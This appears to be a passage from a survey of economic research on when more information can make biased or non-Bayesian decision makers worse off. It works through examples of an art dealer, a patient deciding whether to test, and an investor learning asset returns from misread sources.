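Braghieri finds that with two states and two possible signals, getting a signal is never worse than getting none, whatever the decision, if and only if the agent's belief after each signal lies between the true prior and the true posterior. With more states or signals, beliefs that are too extreme always make some decision go worse than it would with no signal, but beliefs that are too cautious may not.

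Braghieri also finds that when a signal has only two possible results, making it more informative helps an agent who knows which result points to which state. Suppose the lenient expert becomes stricter and approves only three fakes in five, while the dealer's belief after an approval stays at 5/8. That belief is now correct, and her average payoff rises from −1.67 to 1. The underreacting dealer's trouble with the graded report arises only because that report has three possible results.

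Whether people overreact or underreact seems to depend on how strong the signal is. Lewis (2024), in *Learn From It*, reprints an abstract in which Ned Augenblick, Eben Lazarus and Michael Thaler argue that people infer too much from weak signals and too little from strong ones. They tested this in settings including abstract experiments and sports betting markets. If they are right, weak signals, such as the lenient expert's approval, are more likely than strong ones to leave people worse off than having no signal.

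### An exact test for when better data can hurt

In *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*, Iqbal and Rainforth (2026) study people who collect data for someone else to act on, such as a drug company whose regulator applies a fixed statistical test. The company can't change the test, so it needs to know whether better data will lead to better decisions.

Their result assumes a finite number of states, a prior that gives each of them some probability, and a rule whose action depends only on the correct posterior b. Both dealers follow such a rule, because each dealer's belief is a fixed function of b. Let r(b) be the expected loss, by the correct posterior, from the action that the rule picks at b. More informative data never raise the expected loss if and only if r is concave. This means that, for any two beliefs b₁ and b₂ and any weight λ between 0 and 1,

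r(λb₁ + (1 − λ)b₂) ≥ λr(b₁) + (1 − λ)r(b₂)

If we count payoffs instead of losses, the inequality reverses and the condition is that the payoff W(b) = −r(b) is convex. Whitmeyer uses the same condition.

This happens because a more informative signal splits a posterior belief into several others that average to it. The expert's grades split a belief of 3/4 into 5/8 and 7/8. The underreacting dealer's payoff is 7.5 at 3/4, but 0 at 5/8 and 13.75 at 7/8, an average of 6.875. She loses 0.625 on the two thirds of paintings that the expert approves, or about 0.42 per painting overall, which is the gap between 5.0 and 4.58. For the overreacting dealer, the lenient expert splits a belief of 1/2, where her payoff is 0, into beliefs of 0 and 9/16, where her payoffs are 0 and −1.875.

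A dealer who updates correctly has a payoff equal to the larger of 0 and 50b − 30, which is convex. The underreacting dealer starts to buy only when the correct belief reaches 0.7, where her payoff jumps from 0 to 5. The dealer who moves twice as far as she should starts to buy at 0.55, where her payoff drops from 0 to −2.5. A convex function can jump only at the endpoints of its domain, so each of these two dealers does worse with some signal than with a less informative one. But no signal can leave the underreacting dealer worse off than she started, because her payoff is never below 0, the payoff from not buying.

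To show that concavity is necessary, Iqbal and Rainforth take any two beliefs at which the inequality fails. They construct a signal that leads to one of these beliefs or to a third, chosen so that the average belief equals the prior. Merging the results that lead to the first two beliefs gives a less informative signal with a lower expected loss.

A mixture of rules can pass the test even when each rule fails it, as long as the data give no information about which rule will apply. Suppose the dealer's caution varies, so that the correct belief at which she starts to buy is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.6 to 1. With any single cut-off above 0.6, her payoff jumps at the cut-off, so the rule fails. Her average payoff over all the cut-offs is 125(b − 0.6)² for beliefs above 0.6 and 0 below, which is convex, so the mixture passes. She averages about 1.9 with the plain report and 3.2 with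 the graded one.

Iqbal and Rainforth also simulate a manufacturer who inspects a batch of goods before a sceptical consumer decides whether to accept it. A policy that inspects as if the manufacturer would make the decision tends to stop when there is enough data for the manufacturer but too little for the consumer, who then accepts fewer than 1% of batches. The average loss is 0.648, compared with 0.524 for a policy that inspects at random until the inspection budget runs out. A policy that takes the consumer's rule into account cuts the loss to 0.265, partly by inspecting for longer.

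### Whitmeyer's theorem

Whitmeyer asks which agents always benefit from better signals, whatever decision they face. The theorem covers any agent whose belief is a fixed function of the correct posterior. There are finitely many states, and the prior gives each one positive probability. The agent takes an action that is best under its own belief, and its choice depends only on that belief. The action's value is its expected payoff under the correct posterior.

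Whitmeyer calls such a rule strictly Blackwell monotone if a more informative signal never lowers the agent's expected payoff in any decision, and a strictly more informative signal raises it in at least one. Only Bayes's rule satisfies both requirements.

The proof again relies on jumps in the payoff. If the agent gets some posterior wrong and its belief varies at all around that posterior, one can design a bet whose threshold is exactly the agent's wrong belief, and the payoff will jump at that posterior. To avoid a jump, the agent must hold the same wrong belief at every posterior nearby. But then a signal that distinguishes between those posteriors can never help the agent, so the agent fails the requirement of a strict gain.

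If we drop that requirement, there are some other rules under which better information cannot hurt the agent when there are only two states. Under these rules, which Whitmeyer calls extreme-belief aversion, the agent keeps its belief between a floor and a cap and otherwise updates correctly. A dealer with a floor of 0.3 and a cap of 0.7 still buys whenever the correct belief is above 3/5, so she averages 5.0 with either the plain or the graded report. If a fake cost her 80 instead of 30, buying would be worthwhile only above 0.8, so she would never buy. Better information cannot hurt her because she behaves like someone who updates correctly but has fewer actions to choose from.

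With three or more states, this exception nearly disappears. Unless the agent gets every posterior right, it must hold the same belief at all posteriors that give every state some probability. The exception is possible with two states because beliefs lie on a line, where a single point, such as the cap, can separate the posteriors the agent gets right from those where its belief stays fixed. With three states, beliefs fill a triangle, which a single point cannot divide, so a region where the agent's belief stays fixed has to cover the whole interior.

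Many well-known models of human error, including conservatism and some versions of confirmation bias, fail Whitmeyer's test because they distort the correct posterior in a fixed way. The theorem doesn't cover the bettor who counts copies, because the number of copies affects his belief but not the correct posterior.

Outside the class of fixed distortions, rules other than Bayes's can satisfy both requirements. Whitmeyer constructs one with a floor and a cap that move further apart as the signal gets more informative. Bayes's rule becomes the only candidate again if we add two conditions. The agent must keep its prior when a signal carries no information, and its belief after a given result, with a given probability in each state, must not depend on what other results were possible.

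### The agent's own view of better signals

All these results judge the agent's choices by the correct posterior. Whitmeyer also judges them by the agent's own beliefs, while keeping the true signal frequencies. By that standard, no signal is worse than none, because the agent changes its action only when it expects to do better. A better signal is then at least as good in every decision, and strictly better in some, if and only if the agent's distortion is affine and never merges two different posteriors. An affine distortion rescales the correct posterior and shifts it by constant amounts.

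Going halfway from the prior to the correct posterior is an affine distortion. The underreacting dealer therefore values the expert's graded report above the plain one, although she does worse with it:

| Expert's report | Value by her own beliefs | Actual value |
|---|---|---|
| Plain approval or rejection | 0.83 | 5.0 |
| Graded approval or rejection | 1.46 | 4.58 |

She undervalues both reports, and if she had to choose between them she would choose the wrong one.

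Other papers also distinguish between meanings of "value". Whitmeyer cites a 2024 working paper by Davide Bordoli, *Non-Bayesian Updating and the Value of Information*, which describes the main features of two natural definitions. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) allows the payoffs to belong to someone other than the agent, such as a person trying to persuade it. It shows that when updating is not Bayesian, ranking signals by their value in decisions does not generally reproduce Blackwell's ranking. The exception is a class of "divisible" rules, which are essentially Bayesian. Whitmeyer lists divisible updating among the rules that fail his own test, so the two results apply different standards.

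In *Meaningful Information*, Braghieri (2026) uses data to estimate how much information people get from a signal, given how they interpret it. In three applications, this amount can differ sharply from what the signal could reveal to someone who interprets it correctly.

### Errors that grow or cancel over many signals

Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2024), in *Welfare Comparisons for Biased Learning*, rank errors by how much harm they do in every possible decision, and find that the ranking can reverse as signals accumulate. With two states and a single signal, one error is no more harmful than another if, whatever the signal turns out to be, the first error leads to a belief between the correct posterior and the belief the second leads to.

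Frick, Iijima and Ishii's 2021 working paper illustrates the reversal with a person who learns about his own ability from good and bad news. Under Bayes's rule, he would multiply his odds by the likelihood ratio of the news. If he is biased, he first raises that ratio to a power c. He underreacts if c is below 1 and overreacts if it is above 1, and c may differ between good and bad news. In a 2014 experiment, Markus Mobius and colleagues estimated c to be 0.27 for good news and 0.17 for bad news.

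Compare a person with those powers to one who uses 0.17 for both. Suppose ability is equally likely to be high or low, and each piece of news is right 80% of the time. One piece of good news should raise belief in high ability to 0.8, but it raises the first person's belief to 0.592 and the second's to 0.559. Both are then offered a bet that wins 3 if ability is high and loses 4 if it is low. The bet is worth taking if the probability of high ability is above 4/7, or about 0.571, so the first person accepts and gains 1.6 on average, while the second declines. They react identically to bad news, so with one signal the first person never does worse than the second.

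With many signals, the second person does better. His equal powers shrink every step in the same proportion, so he always favours the state that more of the news supports, as he should. The first person favours high ability whenever more than about 39% of the news is good. If each names the more likely state after 20 pieces of news, the first is wrong about 1.6% of the time and the second about 0.16%.

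Frick and colleagues measure how fast a person learns by how atypical the news would have to be to leave him undecided. Their index is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the mix of news that would leave him undecided from the true mix, taken in whichever state gives the lower value. The index is 0.223 for equal powers and 0.092 for the uneven ones. The chance of a wrong choice shrinks exponentially at this rate, so the person with uneven powers needs about 2.4 times as many signals for similar reliability.

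Applying the same power to every signal gives the same index as correct updating, however far that power is from 1. After enough signals, even a severe uniform underreaction therefore does less harm than a tiny uneven one. But that can take many signals. If a decision requires a belief of 95%, someone who updates correctly needs three more pieces of good news than bad, while someone with a power of 0.17 needs thirteen more.

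Uneven reactions also remove the protection that underreaction gives against a single signal. Suppose our dealer consults independent experts, each of whom is right about 80% of genuine paintings and 80% of fakes. She uses a power of 0.9 for approvals and 0.1 for rejections, so she underreacts to every report. With the original payoffs of 20 and −30, her results are:

| Number of experts | Her average payoff | Payoff with correct updating |
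|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 7.8 |
| 5 | −0.1 | 8.6 |
| 20 | −1.9 | 10.0 |
| Unlimited | −5 | 10 |

She does best with one expert, and with five she does slightly worse than with none. An approval and a rejection should cancel and return her belief to 1/2, but they leave it at 0.75, and she buys. Her belief is then no longer between the prior and the correct posterior, even though she underreacted at each step. Between five experts and twenty, her payoff rises and falls but never gets back to 5.0.

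In the long run she becomes certain that every painting is genuine. At this level of accuracy, a fake gets four rejections for every approval, so the same thing happens to anyone who reacts to approvals more than four times as strongly as to rejections. Frick and colleagues find that when two people are heading for the same false certainty, the one who learns more slowly does better.

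## A patient with a wrong estimate of risk and a misread test

The dealer who misjudged her expert started from the right prior. *The benefits of being misinformed* (Roel and Staab, 2021) considers people who start from a wrong prior and also misread the evidence. It shows that the two errors can offset each other, so someone who makes both need not do worse than someone who makes only one. The main example is a patient who may have caught an infectious disease.

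An earlier version of the paper was the last chapter of Roel's doctoral thesis, *Essays in behavioral economics* (2018). The paper seems never to have appeared in a journal. In April 2026, the EconPapers publication list *Details about Manuel Staab* included it only as a working paper.

### Treat, test or carry on

The patient can start treatment at once, carry on as normal, or take a test and decide when the result arrives. Treating at once is worth 5 if he is infected, and carrying on is worth 5 if he is not. Testing first and then making the right choice is worth 4, because he has to wait for the result. Every other outcome is worth 0. The test is right 75% of the time, whether or not he is infected, and the true risk of infection is 1/2.

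If he takes the test and follows the result, his expected payoff is 4 × 0.75 = 3. Treating at once and carrying on as normal each have an expected payoff of 5 × 1/2 = 2.5, so he should take the test.

More generally, if his estimate of the risk is μ, he expects 5μ from treating at once and 5(1 − μ) from carrying on. He expects 3 from testing whatever μ is, because the test is equally accurate in both cases. He therefore takes the test if his estimate is between 0.4 and 0.6.

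Now suppose he misreads 40% of results without knowing it, so that he takes some positives for negatives and some negatives for positives. He makes the right choice if the test is right and he reads it correctly, or if the test is wrong and he misreads it. The probability of this is

0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.55

Testing then gives him an average of 4 × 0.55 = 2.2. He still expects 3, which puts the test's perceived value at 0.5, so he takes it. Its actual value is −0.3, because he averages 0.3 less than he would if no test existed.

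Suppose he also overestimates the risk as 0.65. He now expects 5 × 0.65 = 3.25 from treating at once, so he skips the test. Treating at once is actually worth 2.5, which is less than he expects but more than the 2.2 he would have averaged with the right estimate.

| His estimate of the risk | Results he misreads | What he does | What he expects | What he gets on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | Tests | 3 | 3 |
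| 0.5 | 40% | Tests | 3 | 2.2 |
| 0.65 | None | Treats at once | 3.25 | 2.5 |
| 0.65 | 40% | Treats at once | 3.25 | 2.5 |

The overestimate helps only because it keeps him from taking the test. Withholding the test from a patient with the right estimate would have the same effect.

Part of the harm comes from the delay rather than the information. If the result came at once and a right choice after it were worth 5, the misread test would be worth 5 × 0.55 = 2.75, which is better than no test. But even a test with no delay can hurt this patient if the true risk is higher. If the risk is 0.6 and he estimates it correctly, treating at once is worth 3. With the test he averages 2.75, because he forgoes treatment whenever he thinks the result is negative. He overreacts to the result, since a reading that is right only 55% of the time should not change his mind.

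### When one error can offset the other

Roel and Staab's condition for offsetting compares the alternative plan, treating at once, with the worst that the original plan, testing, could become. If the patient takes the test but ignores the result, always treating is worth 4 × 1/2 = 2, and so is never treating. The worst case is therefore worth 2. Treating at once is worth 2.5, so in Roel and Staab's terms it "worst-case dominates" testing.

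Their theorem concerns an agent who misreads signals without knowing it. The agent would choose one plan with the right prior and another with a wrong prior. The wrong prior is an advantage under some pattern of misreading if and only if the second plan worst-case dominates the first, judged by the true probabilities.

The agent may have to misread one kind of result far more often than the other. If both kinds are equally easy to misread, the alternative has to beat the original plan when the signal is pure noise. The patient's example meets this condition too, because following a coin toss after the delay would be worth 2. The conditions are stricter still if the agent misreads every available signal in the same way, because the alternative plan may also rely on a signal.

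These conditions show that some misreading would be enough, but not how much. If the patient misreads a share m of results, testing is worth 3 − 2m, which falls below 2.5 only when m is above 1/4. The size of the error in his risk estimate also matters. An estimate of 0.58 is wrong but changes nothing, because he still takes the test.

At a true risk of 1/2, underestimating the risk can help just as much as overestimating it. A patient who estimates it at 0.35 carries on as normal and averages 2.5. If the true risk is 0.42, however, the direction of the error matters, because carrying on is worth 2.9 but treating at once is worth only 2.1, slightly less than the misread test.

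### Naive and sophisticated patients

A *naive* agent is unaware of its error, while a *sophisticated* agent knows about it and adjusts for it. In Roel and Staab's model, this distinction applies only to misreading, because an agent that knew its prior was wrong would correct the prior.

Sophistication doesn't let the patient recover a misread result, but it does let him decide whether the test is still worth taking. With the right estimate of the risk and 40% of results misread, a sophisticated patient values the test at 2.2, skips it and gets 2.5. A naive patient's payoff keeps falling as he misreads more results, down to 2 when half are wrong. A sophisticated patient's payoff never falls below 2.5. (Roel and Staab rule out misreading more than half, since anyone who did so would do better to swap the labels.)

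A wrong estimate of the risk can't help a sophisticated patient, because he ranks his options correctly for whatever estimate he has. With the right estimate he picks the best option, so a wrong one can only lead him to an equal or worse choice. A naive patient overvalues the test, so he ranks his options wrongly even with the right estimate, and a wrong estimate can push him toward a better choice by accident. He still can't do better than a sophisticated patient who has the right estimate and misreads results equally often.

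But if both patients have the same wrong estimate, the sophisticated one can do worse. Here Roel and Staab use a milder error, in which the patient takes 20% of positive results for negative but never misreads a negative. If he is infected, he now gets the right answer with probability 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. If he is not, he gets it with probability 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.8. At an estimate of μ, the test is therefore worth

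4 × [0.6μ + 0.8(1 − μ)] = 3.2 − 0.8μ

At the true risk of 1/2, the test yields 2.8 on average and treating at once yields 2.5, so the test is still better. Suppose both patients put the risk at 0.59. The naive patient expects 3 from the test and 2.95 from treating at once, so he takes the test and averages 2.8. The sophisticated patient correctly calculates that the test would yield only 2.73 at a risk of 0.59, so he treats at once and averages 2.5.

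The patient's overestimate of his risk made treatment look too good, but the naive patient's equally unfounded trust in the test offset this error. Learning about the misreading removes that trust and leaves the overestimate in place.

Roel and Staab conclude that only naive agents can benefit from having both errors. Their argument supports this when a wrong prior is added to misreading, but their example contradicts it when misreading is added to a wrong prior. Suppose the true risk is 0.8 and a patient puts it at 0.55. If he reads results correctly, he expects 3 from the test and 2.75 from treatment, so he takes the test and gets 3. If he misreads 40% of results and knows it, he values the test at only 2.2, so he chooses treatment without testing and gets 5 × 0.8 = 4.

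### When a false result helps

A patient who has already taken an unnecessary test can sometimes benefit from a false result. Roel and Staab imagine a laboratory technician who sees the patient's history and realises that the doctor has underestimated the risk. The technician can't tell whether the patient is infected, but can change the test result the doctor reads.

Suppose the doctor puts the risk at 0.5 when it is really 0.9. The doctor orders a test and follows the result, which is worth 3. If the technician reports every result as positive, the patient always gets treatment, which is worth 4 × 0.9 = 3.6. Treating at once would have been worth 4.5, but the test has already delayed treatment by the time the technician reports the result.

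If the true risk is 0.7, the same deception does harm, because treating every patient after the test is worth 4 × 0.7 = 2.8, while following honest results is worth 3. The doctor should have started treatment without a test, which would have been worth 3.5, but once the doctor has a result, it is worth using. False results help only when the risk is above 3/4, because a patient who tests negative is then still more likely to be infected than not. In general, Roel and Staab find that falsifying a fallible signal can help a naive agent with a wrong prior if and only if the best action under the true probabilities is the same whatever the signal is.

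To help, the false results must also favour the right side. Random errors equally likely in both directions never help a naive agent, however wrong its prior is. In the example, the test's value is 4 times the share of correct answers, so any such errors reduce it.

### Other errors that offset each other

In Roel and Staab's business example, a chief executive can pay 0.5 for a small trial launch that reveals whether a product will succeed. A large campaign then earns 1 if the product succeeds and loses 4 if it fails. A moderate launch earns 0.8 or loses 1.2, and a low-key launch earns nothing either way.

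Suppose the chance of success is 65%. The moderate launch is worth 0.10. The trial is worth 0.65 − 0.5 = 0.15 to an executive who reads it correctly, since she runs the large campaign only after good news. If she unknowingly takes one bad result in five for a good one, she sometimes runs the large campaign for a product that will fail, and the trial's worth drops to

0.65 − 0.35 × 0.2 × 4 − 0.5 = −0.13

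She would do better if she were overconfident. At an estimate of 75%, she expects 0.30 from the moderate launch and 0.25 from the trial, so she skips the trial and earns 0.10 on average. Her misreading makes her take more risk after market research than she would have taken without it.

An agent with a misspecified model can also do better by departing from Bayes's rule, as Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2025) show in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*. Massari explains how this is possible for predictions. Bayes's rule guarantees predictions as accurate as those of the best single hypothesis the agent considers, but a combination of hypotheses may be more accurate than any one of them.

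The agent in Liang's example eventually took a losing bet because it followed Bayes's rule. If it had kept giving its two hypotheses equal weight, its prediction would have stayed at 0.65, close to the true 2/3, and it would have kept declining the bet.

### What an adviser would have to know

An adviser would have to know the true risk, as well as both errors and their sizes, to safely use these results as a reason to hide tests from people who misread them or to let patients go on overestimating their risks.

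Suppose an adviser knows that the patient has the right estimate but misreads some results, and wonders whether to frighten him into treatment. Frightening him raises his payoff from 2.2 to 2.5 if he misreads 40% of results, but lowers it from 2.8 to 2.5 if he misreads only 10%. If the adviser thinks these two rates are equally likely, the expected gain to the patient is zero. In the terms used earlier, the patient has supraoptimal knowledge if he takes the test with a 40% error rate, and suboptimal knowledge if he skips it when his error rate would be 10%.

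An adviser who knows enough to help the patient by deceiving him could instead tell him that he misreads the test. If the patient's estimate of the risk is right, this works at least as well as any deception about the risk, because he becomes a sophisticated patient with the right prior. But if his estimate is wrong, the warning can lower his payoff, as it would for the naive patient who put the risk at 0.59.

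Correcting only the estimate can also do harm. A patient who misreads 40% of results and puts the risk at 0.65 skips the test, and his average payoff is 2.5. If an adviser persuades him that the risk is 0.5, he takes the test and his average falls to 2.2. Teaching him to read results without correcting his estimate changes nothing, because he still skips the test. Doing both raises his average to 3. Roel and Staab warn of a similar problem with vaccines. Increasing people's confidence in how companies develop them might fail to persuade sceptics, and could even harden their opposition, if they still misread the evidence on safety.

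Economists call this a problem of the second best. In 1956 Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster argued that when several conditions for an ideal outcome fail, fixing some of them need not improve matters. *Second‐Best Considerations in Correcting Cognitive Biases* (Besharov, 2004) applies this to errors of judgement and finds that correcting every known bias may help or hurt if others remain unknown. In one of its examples, which comes from Matthew Rabin, people who tend to save too little may save about the right amount if they also overestimate how much they will need in retirement. An observer who could measure both errors could not tell that these people were saving the right amount without knowing how much they ought to save.

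There is some evidence for the separate parts of the patient's problem. A 2015 review by Penny Whiting and colleagues, which Roel and Staab cite, found that health professionals often misinterpret diagnostic tests and especially overstate their accuracy. *Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others* (Loewenstein, Moore and Weber, 2006) reports three experiments in which participants put a positive value on information even when acquiring it reduced their earnings. These findings make it plausible that people overvalue a test, but they don't show how often a wrong estimate of risk happens to protect them from it.

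## An investor who misunderstands one of several sources

The bettor, the dealer and the patient all misjudged the information that hurt them. Information can also hurt someone who understands it perfectly but misunderstands something else she relies on. *Robustly Non-Harmful Information for Biased Learners* (Kornemann, 2026) studies this case. An agent learns several quantities at once from "background" sources, which it partly misreads. A provider then adds one more source, which the agent reads correctly.

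Kornemann's main example is an investor who decides how much to hold of two risky assets. She likes a high return and dislikes risk, and the assets are equally risky and uncorrelated. Under Kornemann's assumptions, her best holding of each asset equals its average return above the risk-free rate, so she holds whatever she estimates that return to be. If the true returns are f₁ and f₂ and her estimates are f̃₁ and f̃₂, her payoff is

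½(f₁² + f₂²) − ½[(f̃₁ − f₁)² + (f̃₂ − f₂)²]

The part in square brackets is her total squared error, and she loses half of it.

### How the sources work and how she reads them

The investor has two background sources. One reports the return on asset 1, and the other reports the average return on both assets. A matrix M contains the true weight of each asset in each report, with a row for each source and a column for each asset. A second matrix, N, contains the weights the investor believes are correct. Suppose she thinks asset 1 enters both reports at 1.25 times its true weight, perhaps because she believes published returns leave out fees she would have to pay.

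| Source | True weights on assets 1 and 2 (M) | Weights she believes in (N) |
|---|---|---|
| Report on asset 1 | 1 and 0 | 1.25 and 0 |
| Report on the average | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.625 and 0.5 |

Both assets truly return 1, so both reports average 1 in the long run. To explain the report on asset 1, she needs 1.25f̃₁ = 1, so she estimates its return as 0.80. To explain the report on the average, she needs 0.625 × 0.80 + 0.5f̃₂ = 1, so she estimates the return on asset 2 as 1.00. She gets asset 2 right only because two errors cancel, since she gives asset 1 too much weight in the average but underestimates its return by the same factor.

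In the general model, every report contains random noise, and the agent sees a new one from each source in every period. It starts with a prior that rules out no values of the unknown quantities, and it never doubts N. Kornemann uses Berk's result, that belief settles on the hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the truth, to show that the agent's belief converges to a single point:

f̃ = (NᵀR⁻¹N)⁻¹ NᵀR⁻¹M f

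Here R contains the variances and covariances that the agent attributes to the noise, ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns, and ⁻¹ marks an inverse. The formula describes a least-squares fit. The agent settles on the f̃ that makes its predictions, Nf̃, as close as possible to the long-run averages of the reports, Mf. If the agent thinks every source has independent noise with a variance of 1, as the investor does, R drops out of the formula and f̃ minimises the unweighted sum of squared gaps. The true noise has no effect in the long run because it averages out.

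With two sources and two unknowns, the investor can explain both reports exactly, so nothing in them tells her that N is wrong.

### A correct report of the sum

Now a provider adds a report of the sum of the two returns, with the same amount of noise, and the investor knows exactly what it measures. The report averages 2, but her estimates add up to only 1.80. No pair of returns fits all three reports as she interprets them, so the least-squares fit moves her estimates to about 0.794 and 1.167. Their sum, 1.960, is much closer to the true sum, but each estimate is further from the true return than before. Her squared error rises from 0.040 to 0.070, and her payoff falls from 0.980 to 0.965.

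Under her model, the truth would explain the reports worst of all:

| Returns on assets 1 and 2 | Predicted report on asset 1 | Predicted average | Predicted sum | Total squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her old estimates: 0.800 and 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.800 | 0.040 |
| Her new estimates: 0.794 and 1.167 | 0.992 | 1.079 | 1.960 | 0.008 |
| The truth: 1 and 1 | 1.250 | 1.125 | 2.000 | 0.078 |
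| Actual long-run reports | 1 | 1 | 2 | |

She has to add another 0.20 of return to her estimates. Adding it to asset 1 would contradict both background reports, and would contradict asset 1's own report by a lot. Adding it to asset 2 contradicts only the average, and by less. She therefore raises her estimate for asset 2, which was already right. That makes her predicted average slightly too high, so she lowers her estimate for asset 1 a little to compensate, although it was already too low.

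Kornemann calls this shift of error from one quantity to another "misinference substitution" and gives a formula for it. Let x be the list of weights in the new report, f̃(0) the agent's belief without it, and f̃(x) the belief with it. Write C for (NᵀR⁻¹N)⁻¹. Then

f̃(x) − f̃(0) = Cx × xᵀ(f − f̃(0)) ÷ (1 + xᵀCx)

The term xᵀ(f − f̃(0)) is the surprise, or how far the new report differs from what the agent expected, which is 0.20 here. The matrix C describes how uncertain the agent thinks its estimates are. For the investor, the variances are 0.64 for asset 1 and 5.0 for asset 2, and the covariance is −0.8. The covariance is negative because, for a given average, a higher return on one asset means a lower return on the other. After many periods, her remaining uncertainty is C divided by the number of periods.

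She uses the surprise to adjust each estimate in proportion to its covariance with the sum, which is 0.64 − 0.8 = −0.16 for asset 1 and 5.0 − 0.8 = 4.2 for asset 2. Multiplying each covariance by the surprise of 0.20 and dividing by 1 + 4.04 gives changes of −0.006 and +0.167. C depends only on how she interprets her sources, and how they actually work affects only the size and direction of her initial error.

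The investor would have welcomed the report, because its perceived value is positive with any finite amount of data.

Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2025), in *Overconfidence and Prejudice*, had already found a similar shift, which they call bias substitution, in an agent with a fixed, inflated view of its own ability. The agent achieves less than it expects and blames several kinds of discrimination, each of which it also observes directly but with noise. If two kinds affect it equally, every source of noise has a variance of 1, and the agent overrates itself by 0.3, it overestimates each kind by 0.10. Cutting the noise variance for the first kind to a quarter lowers that overestimate to 0.033 but raises the other to 0.133, because the agent still has to explain its disappointing results. Cutting the noise variance for both kinds to a quarter lowers both overestimates to 0.05. Heidhues and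 colleagues prove that a proportional improvement like this always reduces every nonzero bias about discrimination and about other people.

They cite a 2022 study as field evidence for bias substitution. In it, Vasiliki Fouka and colleagues found that the arrival of Black residents in northern US cities reduced stereotyping of Irish and Italian immigrants. This fits the mechanism, but stereotyping fell because a new group arrived, not because people had better information about the immigrants.

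### When a new report can hurt

A correctly read report always moves the agent's estimate of the combination it measures toward the truth, never past it, and a more precise report moves it further. If there is only one unknown quantity, no other estimate can get worse, so the report can't do harm. For example, an investor with a single asset estimates its return at 0.80 because she thinks her source exaggerates by a quarter. After correctly reading a report of equal precision, she raises her estimate to 0.878. The dealer also had only one quantity to learn, but she misread the expert's report itself, so this protection did not apply to her.

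With two or more unknowns, every report can do harm. For each choice of x, Kornemann finds background sources and a misreading of them that make the agent worse off for almost all values of f, with exceptions such as a return of exactly zero on asset 1. The examples use ordinary sources. Any report that gives asset 2 at least as much weight as asset 1, with the same sign, makes both of our investor's estimates worse. If her background sources covered asset 1 and the difference between the two returns, a further report on the difference could also make both estimates worse.

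A report on a single asset does this kind of harm only if the investor misreads her sources more unevenly. Suppose she overstates asset 1's weight by 10% in its own report and by 50% in the average. Her initial estimates are 0.909 and 0.636. A correct report on asset 1 improves the first to 0.950 but lowers the second to 0.575, and her squared error rises from 0.140 to 0.183.

Whether a correct report hurts her sometimes depends on the actual returns. Suppose both assets return 1 and she overstates every weight by 25%. She estimates both returns at 0.80, and a correct report on asset 1 moves her estimates to 0.878 and 0.722, which is worse overall. But if asset 2 returned −1, she would start with an estimate of −0.80 for it, and the same downward shift would bring that estimate closer to the truth.

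The harm has no upper limit, although Kornemann obtains very large losses only from very large misreadings. A misreading of any size can cause harm. If our investor overstates the weights by 1% instead of 25%, the report of the sum still raises her squared error by about 65%, but only from 0.000098 to 0.000161. Kornemann notes that the harm from a given report shrinks to zero as the misreading does. The result shows that an exact guarantee needs an exactly correct model, without implying that tiny misreadings are dangerous.

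### How precise should a report be?

In the original example, the provider could report on asset 1, the one the investor is wrong about. A report as precise as her background sources moves her to 0.878 on asset 1 and 0.902 on asset 2. She does worse on asset 2, but her total squared error falls from 0.040 to 0.024.

That is the best precision for this report. As the report becomes more precise, her estimate of asset 1 keeps improving, but her estimate of asset 2 falls, and the error this adds outweighs the improvement. Once the report is about 5.6 times as precise as a background source, she would do better without it. With unlimited precision, she knows that asset 1 returns exactly 1 and concludes that asset 2 returns 0.75, for a squared error of 0.0625. A perfect report therefore gives her more information about asset 1 than is optimal, even though she never misreads it.

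Callahan and Catanach (2026), in *On the Misinformation in a Statistical Experiment*, find the same kind of problem in the design of scientific experiments. When the scientist's model is wrong, the designs that standard methods rank as most informative can amplify bias and lead to confident but false conclusions. Callahan and Catanach argue for criteria that penalise errors of inference instead of assuming that more information is always better.

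### Choosing a safe report

A provider cannot guarantee that a report will be harmless just by knowing exactly how the background sources work. Kornemann shows that for any M and any report, some misreading, even one very close to M, makes the report harmful. A provider who knows N and R can guarantee that a report is harmless, even without knowing anything about M, by calculating C and choosing a report for which Cx points in the same direction as x. Such an x is an eigenvector of C, and C always has a full set of eigenvectors at right angles to one another.

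The agent attributes a surprise in such a report entirely to the combination that the report measures. The report shrinks the part of the agent's error along x and leaves the part at right angles to x unchanged, so by Pythagoras's theorem the total squared error can't rise. With any other report, the belief moves in a different direction, Cx. An initial error at right angles to Cx, but not to x, then grows, and some M would produce that error.

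One safe report for the investor has weights of about 0.985 on asset 1 and 0.175 on asset 2. It could track a portfolio with 5.6 units of asset 1 for each unit of asset 2. The table compares it with other reports. In the middle two columns, every report has noise with a variance of 1.

| Added report | Her estimates | Squared error | Squared error with unlimited precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.800 and 1.000 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
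| Sum of both returns | 0.794 and 1.167 | 0.070 | 0.086 |
| Asset 1 | 0.878 and 0.902 | 0.024 | 0.0625 |
| Asset 2 | 0.800 and 1.000 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Safe mix: 0.985 and 0.175 | 0.864 and 1.011 | 0.0185 | 0.0012 |
| Separate reports on both assets | 0.870 and 0.983 | 0.017 | 0 |

The safe mix slightly worsens her estimate of asset 2, because it is safe for the total squared error but not for each estimate. Making the mix more precise only lowers that total. A second safe mix, at right angles to the first, has weights of −0.175 and 0.985. It lowers her total squared error only to 0.039, because it measures a combination that she already has nearly right. A provider who also knows M can tell which mix would help more.

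Separate reports on both assets also work well here. They are not safe in general, because the damage from one can outweigh the benefit of the other. But if they are precise enough relative to the background sources, they bring any agent close to the truth. The precision required depends on how the agent interprets the sources, which the provider may not know.

Suppose the provider knows only that N is one of several possibilities. If R is fixed, the provider can still guarantee safety if and only if some x is an eigenvector of C under every one of them. For example, the provider may know that the agent attributes each background source to a single quantity, as a careless reader might treat a market average as news about one company. A report on any one quantity is then safe, even if the provider doesn't know which source the agent links to which quantity.

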